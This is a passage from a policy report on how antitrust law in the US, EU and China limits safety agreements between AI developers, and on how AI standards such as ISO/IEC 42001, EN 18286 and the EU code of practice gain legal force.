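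The deposit is easier to collect, because the escrow agent is in Switzerland and can pay out on a final ruling without an American judge. The contract would have to say who receives the money. If it goes to the French and Chinese developers, they have a reason to bring weak claims as well as good ones. It could instead fund safety research, much as the Bangladesh settlements paid for repairs, but then the two rivals might not think a case worth the lawyers' fees. An independent claimant like the unions would be more useful in that case.

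All of this assumes that the American developer sells access to a model running on its own servers and can switch it off. If the developer had published the weights for anyone to download, the order on day 20 would come too late to withdraw the model, though the rivals could still claim the deposit.

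## How competition law limits agreements between developers

In the invented case, the American developer could answer its rivals by claiming that the contract it broke was illegal from the start. Competition law forbids many agreements between competitors, and courts won't enforce a contract that violates it. A safety agreement must therefore comply with competition law before its deposits and arbitrators can deter developers from breaking it.

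Companies that keep to an illegal agreement also take a risk. In the United States, customers who prove that the agreement harmed them can recover three times their loss, and any one member may have to pay the whole sum. Suppose customers proved that the late release of a model had cost them $500 million. A single member could then owe $1.5 billion, more than the $1 billion deposit it would forfeit by breaking the contract. These figures are invented, and customers would struggle to prove how much an earlier release would have earned them, but a company's lawyers will notice that obeying the agreement could cost more than breaking it.

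### Section 1 and Article 101

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any contract, so the Supreme Court has limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to hold back a model doesn't violate it.

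Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without asking what effect they had. Price fixing and dividing up customers are the usual examples, and Holland & Knight add agreements to restrict output. The claimant has to prove little more than the agreement itself, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the claimant to show harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement benefits competition, and the claimant can argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

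Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". If the object is harmful enough, authorities don't have to prove an effect. The article's list of examples includes agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes an agreement to slow AI development. But an agreement is still lawful if the companies prove that it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

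The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and a prohibited agreement is automatically void. Arbitration doesn't avoid these rules, because in *Eco Swiss* (1999) the European Court of Justice told national courts to treat Article 101 as a matter of public policy when someone asks them to annul an arbitration award. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also specifically prohibits agreements that restrict the development of new technology or products. The three developers' contract would therefore have to satisfy three competition laws, and permission under one would not count under the others.

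### Safety as a defence

The American National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that engineers who underbid each other would cut corners and produce buildings that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether it was true. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and the society was arguing that competition itself did the harm. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry that considers itself an exception should make that case to Congress.

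The argument for slowing AI, like the engineers' argument, is that competition makes rivals careless. It may well be the stronger argument, because an unsafe AI model could harm far more people than an unsafe bridge. But a court that followed the 1978 ruling would not consider which argument is stronger.

In the same ruling, however, the Court accepted that a professional rule can promote competition. Developers could argue that a common safety test does this, because customers can't judge a model's safety themselves and more of them would buy if they could compare models. This argument is fairly strong for a testing standard but weak for a limit on research, because customers can't compare or buy a model that nobody has trained.

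A 1969 case against carmakers shows why enforcers distrust industry-wide cooperation on safety. That January, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since the 1950s not to compete over pollution controls. The companies had arranged to share their patents on this equipment without charge, which looked like a public-spirited response to smog. According to the government, they had also agreed to install the equipment only on common dates, and had held back devices they could have fitted earlier. Under such an arrangement, no company could gain much by inventing a better device. The carmakers settled that year through a consent decree, a court order that the parties negotiate, which banned agreements to delay such equipment. They admitted nothing and the government never had to prove its allegations, so the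 decree is better evidence of what worries enforcers than of what a court would condemn.

The European Commission went further in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total in its first cartel decision based entirely on a restriction of technical development. The Volkswagen group, BMW and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how much fluid a car would typically use. Each could then be confident that no rival would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that it accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck, quality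 standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

A common minimum can easily become a maximum, even though AI developers could fairly object that a safety agreement commits its members to do more for the public, while the carmakers agreed to do less than they could have. If three developers agree on two months of outside testing, none of them has much reason to pay for a third month, and each knows that the others won't embarrass it by doing so. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address this problem in a passage on sustainability standards, which allows members of a scheme to impose binding requirements on one another, provided that each remains free to go further and nobody forces outsiders to comply. "Sustainability" may not cover AI safety, but the guidelines show that a binding standard can be lawful in Europe.

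A body that writes or interprets standards can also be liable. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water gets low. A vice-president of the leading competitor sat on the society's subcommittee for this part of the code. He helped draft an inquiry about such delays, and the subcommittee's chairman replied in the society's name, implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

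The same could happen if a developer's employee, on loan to an AI safety body, ruled that a rival's safeguards were inadequate. The body could exclude such employees from decisions about competitors, but it would then lose some of the expertise it brought them in for.

### Four kinds of agreement, from safest to riskiest

| Agreement | Legal risk | Likely treatment | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
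| Sharing threat information | Low | Rule of reason | Adding prices, customers or product plans |
| Common test methods | Low to moderate | Rule of reason | A test that suits one company's models, or that reveals release dates |
| Common minimum safeguards | Moderate | Rule of reason, unless the rule hides a limit on output | Costs that newcomers can't meet, or a ban on doing more |
| Agreed delay or limit on development | High | Possibly illegal outright in the US, and a restriction "by object" in the EU | Members that together control most of the market |

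Threat information is the safest to share because the US agencies have already considered something very similar. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. A warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards is the same kind of technical information.

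Even when the antitrust risk is low, cautious lawyers may advise developers not to cooperate. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how developers have responded to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese companies. The article's writers helped to develop the legislation they recommend, and they concede that commercial and personal rivalries also get in the way. Still, stopping distillation protects the companies' own products, so they had good reason to cooperate if they thought the law allowed it.

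Common test methods resemble the standardised AdBlue filler neck, which the European Commission said raised no competition concerns. Test results are more sensitive than methods, because rivals could learn from an unreleased model's score what its developer is about to release and roughly when. To avoid this, developers could send their scores only to the evaluator.

When competitors agree on common safeguards, they begin to influence what each of them may sell. The commentator aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model can clear it. The rule in the invented case only just falls into this group. It bars a release until the tests are complete, but each developer waits only for its own tests and can release as soon as they end. A contract that required a two-month wait, however quickly the evaluator finished,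 would start to look like an agreed delay.

Agreements to delay carry the most legal risk, even when the reason is good. Just Security gives the example of American companies jointly limiting early access to their best models so that Chinese companies have less to distil. One company can't achieve this alone, because the Chinese companies could distil any comparable model instead. But the article accepts that such an agreement could resemble a restriction of output, and so might be illegal outright. The companies could reply that courts usually reserve outright condemnation for kinds of agreement they know well, and that no court has yet judged an AI safety pause. The court might then apply the rule of reason, but under the 1978 ruling it still couldn't count safety as a benefit.

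Holland & Knight note that wording also matters, because a court will view a promise to slow down collectively differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. Unfortunately, joint research, the lawful option, leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

Sanctions add a separate legal risk. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. It had its own tribunals, fined members who broke the rules, and cut off shops that sold copies. The Supreme Court condemned the arrangement in 1941, partly because the guild acted as a kind of private government. But in 1985 the Court declined to treat expulsion from an industry body as automatically illegal where the body had no market power and controlled nothing that a competitor needed. An expelled member would therefore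 have a weak case if it lost only its invitation to meetings, but a much stronger one if it lost access to computing power because cloud providers had agreed to deal only with members. Expulsion that does more harm to a member deters breaches better, but it also more closely resembles an illegal boycott.

### Protection under existing law

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the discussion of waivers suggests. They can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways, but none eliminates it.

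The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their venture, claimants can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Two developers could use the act for a joint laboratory that studies how to control AI agents, but hardly for an agreement to slow development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict a partner's separate research. According to Just Security, researchers who need to warn each other quickly often have no formal contract to report to the government.

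In 2004, Congress extended the same protection to organisations that develop standards, which partly addressed the Hydrolevel problem. The extension does not cover the companies that take part, so OpenAI would not gain protection by sitting on a standards committee.

Companies can also request a business review letter from the Justice Department. They describe a plan, and the Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The letter suits a definite plan, such as a common test run by a named evaluator. But getting one often takes months, and the Department can change its mind. The letter also doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general, or customers who have their own claims.

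Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act give much stronger protection. The president, or an official acting for him, can invite companies to make an agreement that helps provide for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against antitrust claims and claims that it broke other contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, so a limit on AI development would be an unusual use of the power. An administration that opposes a slowdown could also refuse to start the process, so companies would still depend on the government, which binding themselves directly was supposed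 to avoid.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving American companies with less official guidance. In February 2026, they asked for comments by 24 April on a replacement. Meanwhile, they were watching AI companies. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions" but determined to prevent unlawful collaboration.

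Amodei's September essay proposing coordination between developers turned this into a public dispute. He admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and in a footnote suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. PYMNTS describes his request as a narrow waiver for work on safety measures. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

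Days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, but that it didn't think the talks needed a waiver. Asianet Newsable, which relays the Bloomberg report, adds that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right, since they were apparently discussing agreements at different ends of the table above.

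Current and former enforcers were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity. His predecessor, Lina Khan, pointed out that existing laws already apply to dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a specific concern.

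Kanter's answer doesn't address the problem developers complain about. Each can delay a model, but says it would lose too much by delaying alone. An enforcer can refuse to grant an exemption on that basis, but showing that safe products are technically possible doesn't refute the argument. Woodward's offer is more practical, and a developer that ignored it while telling Congress that the law was unclear would look a little insincere.

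*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. They were less evenly split than the public argument suggests. One cited the engineers' case and warned that agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety, because they would soon be asked to do the same for other social goals. Another proposed leaving competition law alone and regulating the developers directly.

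Bloomberg reported in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but the Chamber's respondents were still asking for it in mid-November. Guidance would help with sharing threat information and perhaps with common tests. Courts might find it persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but an agency can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't enacted.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

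On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create one. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The bill lists six kinds of security risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers.

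Public descriptions of the bill focus on information sharing. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), opens with Chinese distillation and mentions "coordinated action" only as something that requires advance notice. But the bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, development or even training of AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction before they began, but they wouldn't have to wait for its approval.

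The companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. A jury might accept this for a two-week pause after a serious incident, but it would be much harder to prove for a six-month slowdown that also saved each company billions in computing costs. One email about profit margins could decide the case. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful competitor take the lead.

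The notices would stay secret. The Justice Department could use them only to seek an injunction, and could not release them under freedom of information law. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes a vulnerability that criminals could exploit, but it would also keep customers and smaller competitors from learning that the largest developers had agreed to hold back a product.

Schiff's office says boycotts and price fixing would stay illegal, but the clause that preserves those bans refers only to the part of the bill on sharing information. Read literally, the part on delays might protect cloud providers that agreed to deny computing power to an unsafe developer, because they too would be "limiting" the training of AI. The requirement of an exclusive purpose would probably rule out price fixing, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the clause to both parts.

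The sponsors tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record lists an amendment to the Senate's version from Schiff and Banks that is probably this one. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July, the day before the senators introduced their own bill, and that the Senate's version had stalled after a vote failed over unrelated disputes. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Bloomberg's source said that negotiators had included the Banks–Schiff proposal in it.

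In early December, it was still uncertain whether the final bill would include the antitrust exemption. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures on chip exports but had not yet released the final package.

### Whether an exemption protects incumbents

Ferguson's "moat" refers to the fear that the largest developers would use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. They could agree on an expensive set of safeguards that they can afford more easily than a start-up, then ask the government to make it compulsory. Some smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS. Financial ties between the large companies add to the concern, because some of the companies that might agree on a rule already profit from one another's success. The commentator aicentral puts Microsoft's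 stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic.

Supporters of the Banks–Schiff bill answer that it would help smaller developers too. Just Security points out that legal uncertainty hurts start-ups most, because they can't afford long legal reviews and don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues in a release from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". The supporters' argument is a good one for threat information, which a small company can use as well as a large one.

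The objection that agreements protect the leading developers from competition is less convincing for delays. If the three leaders stop for six months and nobody else does, outsiders get six months to catch up. The leaders benefit if the law then makes outsiders stop too, or if they keep selling their existing models at a profitable price while none of them has to spend money on the next one. In the second case, customers would pay for the delay even if no competitor left the market. Congress could reduce both dangers by setting an end date for each agreement, publishing at least an outline of it, and exempting small developers whose models fall below the capability threshold.

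### Duties that a government imposes

Section 1 applies only to agreements. If Congress orders every developer to wait for an outside test, each waits because the law requires it, so a claimant has no agreement to challenge, even if the test and the delay are the same as they would be under an agreement. No one would have to prove that the rule helps competition either, because Congress, unlike a court, may decide that safety matters more.

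Developers may ask for such a law together. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision about railways that campaigned against truckers, competitors have generally been free to lobby jointly for legislation, including legislation that harms their rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore jointly lobby for a compulsory six-month delay, but they could not safely agree to start the delay themselves while Congress considered it.

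Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement immune from competition law. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940, after oil companies on trial for propping up petrol prices argued that the government had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House Accord poses the same problem, since its six signatories have promised to meet regularly and set standards. President Trump's signature makes a federal prosecution less likely for now, but customers and states could still sue.

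A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly chooses to displace competition and actively supervises what they do. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, because the state had not supervised the board when it told cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. If California let a panel of developers decide which models were safe enough to release, the developers would be shielded only if state officials had the power to overrule the panel and used it.

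European law also exempts companies from Article 101 when legislation leaves them no choice, but not when it only encourages them. In the invented case, the American developer could therefore challenge the contract as an illegal restraint, but it would have no such defence against a law that required the same test. Its French and Chinese rivals would again need an American authority to enforce that law.

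## Standards bodies and how their documents gain legal force

A law that requires a safety test has to describe the test or refer to an existing description. Few legislators could say how many attempts a model should get at breaking into a simulated bank, and any number they put in a statute would soon be out of date, so they usually state the aim and leave the details to a standards body. Developers writing a contract can do the same, so laws and contracts can refer to the same document.

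### Who writes the standards, and who votes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private associations in Geneva, write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Companies can't vote, but national bodies appoint their employees as experts, who do much of the drafting. A multinational may have people in several delegations. The United States, France and China, home to the three developers in the invented case, all take part and so already vote on the same texts.

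CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies, also consist of national standards bodies, but larger countries' votes count for more. When either body adopts a standard, every member must publish it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The two bodies set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was looking into a complaint about the committee, that seven Commission officials follow its work. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or draft.

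The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, issues its documents without a vote. Its staff publish a draft, collect comments from anyone who sends them, and decide what to change. They wrote the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 this way. NIST can't make a company follow the framework, but it has practical experience of testing because CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, is part of NIST.

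The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest membership of these bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and only frontier developers can join. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as capability thresholds and how to test for them. The reports are not formal standards, and outsiders such as hospitals or start-ups have no right to object to a draft. Six companies that know the subject can agree on a text much faster than several dozen countries can, but they would also have to follow it.

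### Certifying a process and testing a model

ISO and IEC, the parent organisations of SC 42, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide who is responsible for what, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification firm, because ISO doesn't certify anyone itself. The firm's auditors read documents, interview staff and check records. If they are satisfied, the firm issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

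The auditors don't need to run a model. The standard also sets no capability threshold, so two developers can both hold certificates even though one accepts risks that the other would refuse. In the invented case, the American developer could have a valid certificate on the day it released its model early. If its own procedures required it to wait for the evaluator, the certification firm could record a failure, and could withdraw the certificate if the developer didn't correct the failure. If its procedures didn't include this requirement, the auditors might have nothing to record.

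An evaluator who tests the model might instead give it fifty simulated networks and count how many it breaks into. Customers learn something about that model from the result, but the developer's next model needs a new test. A process audit can find faults that such a test would miss, such as nobody at the company having clear authority to stop a release. But an audit can't establish whether a model is above the threshold, which the rule in the invented case depends on.

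The European Commission has considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or policing, to have a quality management system. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had found the standard unsuitable, partly because the two texts define risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own commercial goals. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, so a company could manage risk very well under ISO's definition and still hurt people.

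CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act. It may well help a company that sells hiring software, but it also covers management processes and was not designed to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

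ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. A voluntary document gains legal force when someone with power over a company attaches consequences to whether the company follows it.

Legislators can give a standards body's document legal force by referring to it in a statute. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially comply with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. California requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety policies. That phrase could well cover the Frontier Model Forum's reports.

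The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's framework, so NIST can change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote by the state legislature. A reference to a fixed edition would keep that power with the legislature, but the old edition would stay in the law until the legislature replaced it.

#### The European presumption of conformity

The EU has a more systematic method. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their committee drafts it. National bodies then consult the public and comment in a stage called the enquiry, normally followed by a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

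The standard remains voluntary even then. A company can use another method if it shows that the method satisfies the law. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that a particular system breaks the law despite meeting the standard. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks the standard is too weak, it can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that followed the same text during the three months in between would have gained no presumption of conformity from it.

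#### Customers, insurers and courts

A large customer can make a standard contractually binding by writing it into its purchasing terms. Shops that accept Visa or Mastercard, for example, have to follow a private data security standard because their contracts with payment companies require it. A shop that ignores the standard can face financial penalties or lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive. Frontier developers have more bargaining power than shops, because a government department that wants one of the best models has only a handful of suppliers and may not want to drop one over a lapsed certificate.

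Insurers can make a standard a condition of cover, as the insurer of American nuclear operators does with INPO membership. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against it. But a developer that dislikes the conditions can usually go without the insurance.

Courts can use a standard even if no contract or statute mentions it. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what reasonable care would have been. The hospital in the earlier example, which had no rights under the developers' contract, could cite a standard that calls for outside tests before release, though it would still have to prove that the early release caused the attack.

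Complying with an industry standard isn't a complete defence. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working receivers, and carrying one was not yet a general custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that followed a weak guideline from its industry association could be held liable for the same reason.

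#### Trade rules

Trade law also gives international standards legal weight. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier.

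If ISO and IEC published a test for cyber capability, a market government such as Australia's would be legally safer adopting that test than inventing its own. A document from the Frontier Model Forum would not offer the same protection, because the Forum is not open to all WTO members, as an international standards body must be.

But the agreement covers goods, while developers mostly sell access to their models as an online service, and the trade rules on standards are weaker for services. Only governments can bring a case. The WTO's appeal body has also had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often block the result by appealing. For now, trade law gives governments a reason to adopt a common standard but does little to make developers follow it.

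### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two routes. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties whether or not they sign. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced ones, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the safety and security chapter applies to 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

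The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, and the code describes how they can do so. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses each model before putting it on the European market, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. The signatory must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

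However, each signatory to the code defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. The code therefore sets a shared standard for how companies assess risk, but no common threshold for when they must stop. The Seoul commitments also lack a common threshold, and no regulator reviews the ones companies choose.

#### Who signed and what it changed

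The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported, and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list either.

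A company that signs the code of practice can demonstrate compliance by following it. The Commission says this gives the company a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than demonstrating compliance in other ways. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. But the code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The Act lets companies rely on the code until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is available, and the first standards request covered only high-risk systems.

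A company that refuses to sign gives up the legal certainty but must still meet the requirements of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to show compliance by other means. In principle, Meta could satisfy the AI Office with a completely different method.

#### The code since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, so he has seen such requests from the companies' side. If he is right, the AI Office now uses the code to assess even companies that rejected it, although those companies can still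 argue that the Act requires less.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. The Act's article on systemic risk requires evaluations but doesn't say that outsiders must carry them out. That requirement comes from the code. A company that hadn't signed the code could therefore have to explain why it had no external evaluator, even though the law doesn't plainly require one.

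The European Commission has also started to interpret the code much as lawyers interpret a statute. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the wording, surrounding text and purpose of a single commitment, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and takes account of practice in other safety-critical industries. It then gives companies that want to comply a checklist for assigning four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The code is voluntary, but each detailed legal analysis of this kind makes it harder to claim that a clause is too vague to follow.

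The main weakness of the EU AI Act is verification. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including reported computing power and evaluation results. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers accidents that happen while a company is still testing a model. The AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle that question.

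In the hypothetical case, an American developer that had signed the code would probably break it by releasing its model in Europe before the evaluator had finished. Its French rival couldn't sue under the code, but it could send its evidence to the AI Office without the American government's help. The rival could do the same if the developer had never signed, though it would then have to argue that the Act itself required the outside test.

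### Standards that arrive late

The experts who wrote the code began in October 2024 and finished in nine months. CEN and CENELEC have needed much longer for the standards on high-risk AI:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 2023 | The Commission formally requests standards |
| Autumn 2025 | The two bodies miss their deadline |
| October 2025 | They announce exceptional measures for six delayed drafts |
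| July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |
| End of 2026 | Target for the delayed drafts |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The postponed rules begin to apply |

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay partly to the size of the task and to heated disputes among hundreds of experts about working methods and participation. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the law. A company that dislikes a law therefore has some reason to prolong committee debates, though a group that large can easily miss a deadline unintentionally.

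The exceptional measures put a small group in charge of finishing the most delayed drafts and let the bodies skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version of the standard. A flaw raised in the enquiry could therefore remain until the committee revised the text, and the Commission would have to catch it before citing the standard. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

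Speeding up some standards has also delayed others. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the bodies' technical board postponed new AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, even though it accepted that some of them met a real market need. A proposal for testing frontier models would also have had to wait unless the Commission had asked for it.

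### Who does the drafting, and who can read the result

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the complaint to the Ombudsman. It argues that a few large technology companies dominate the work on AI standards. In response, the European Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission also says it holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. An expert counted as independent could be a consultant whose clients include a large developer, so the complainant wants consultants to name their clients.

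The EU funds some groups to make the committees a little more balanced. Across all fields, not only AI, it gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000. A small-business organisation that also receives EU money leads the JTC 21 group responsible for risk and quality management. These groups have real influence, but a frontier developer can easily pay for an engineer to attend every meeting for five years, while a consumer group has to decide which meetings it can afford. The Commission is right that the work needs industry's expertise, and developers have most of the expertise on frontier models.

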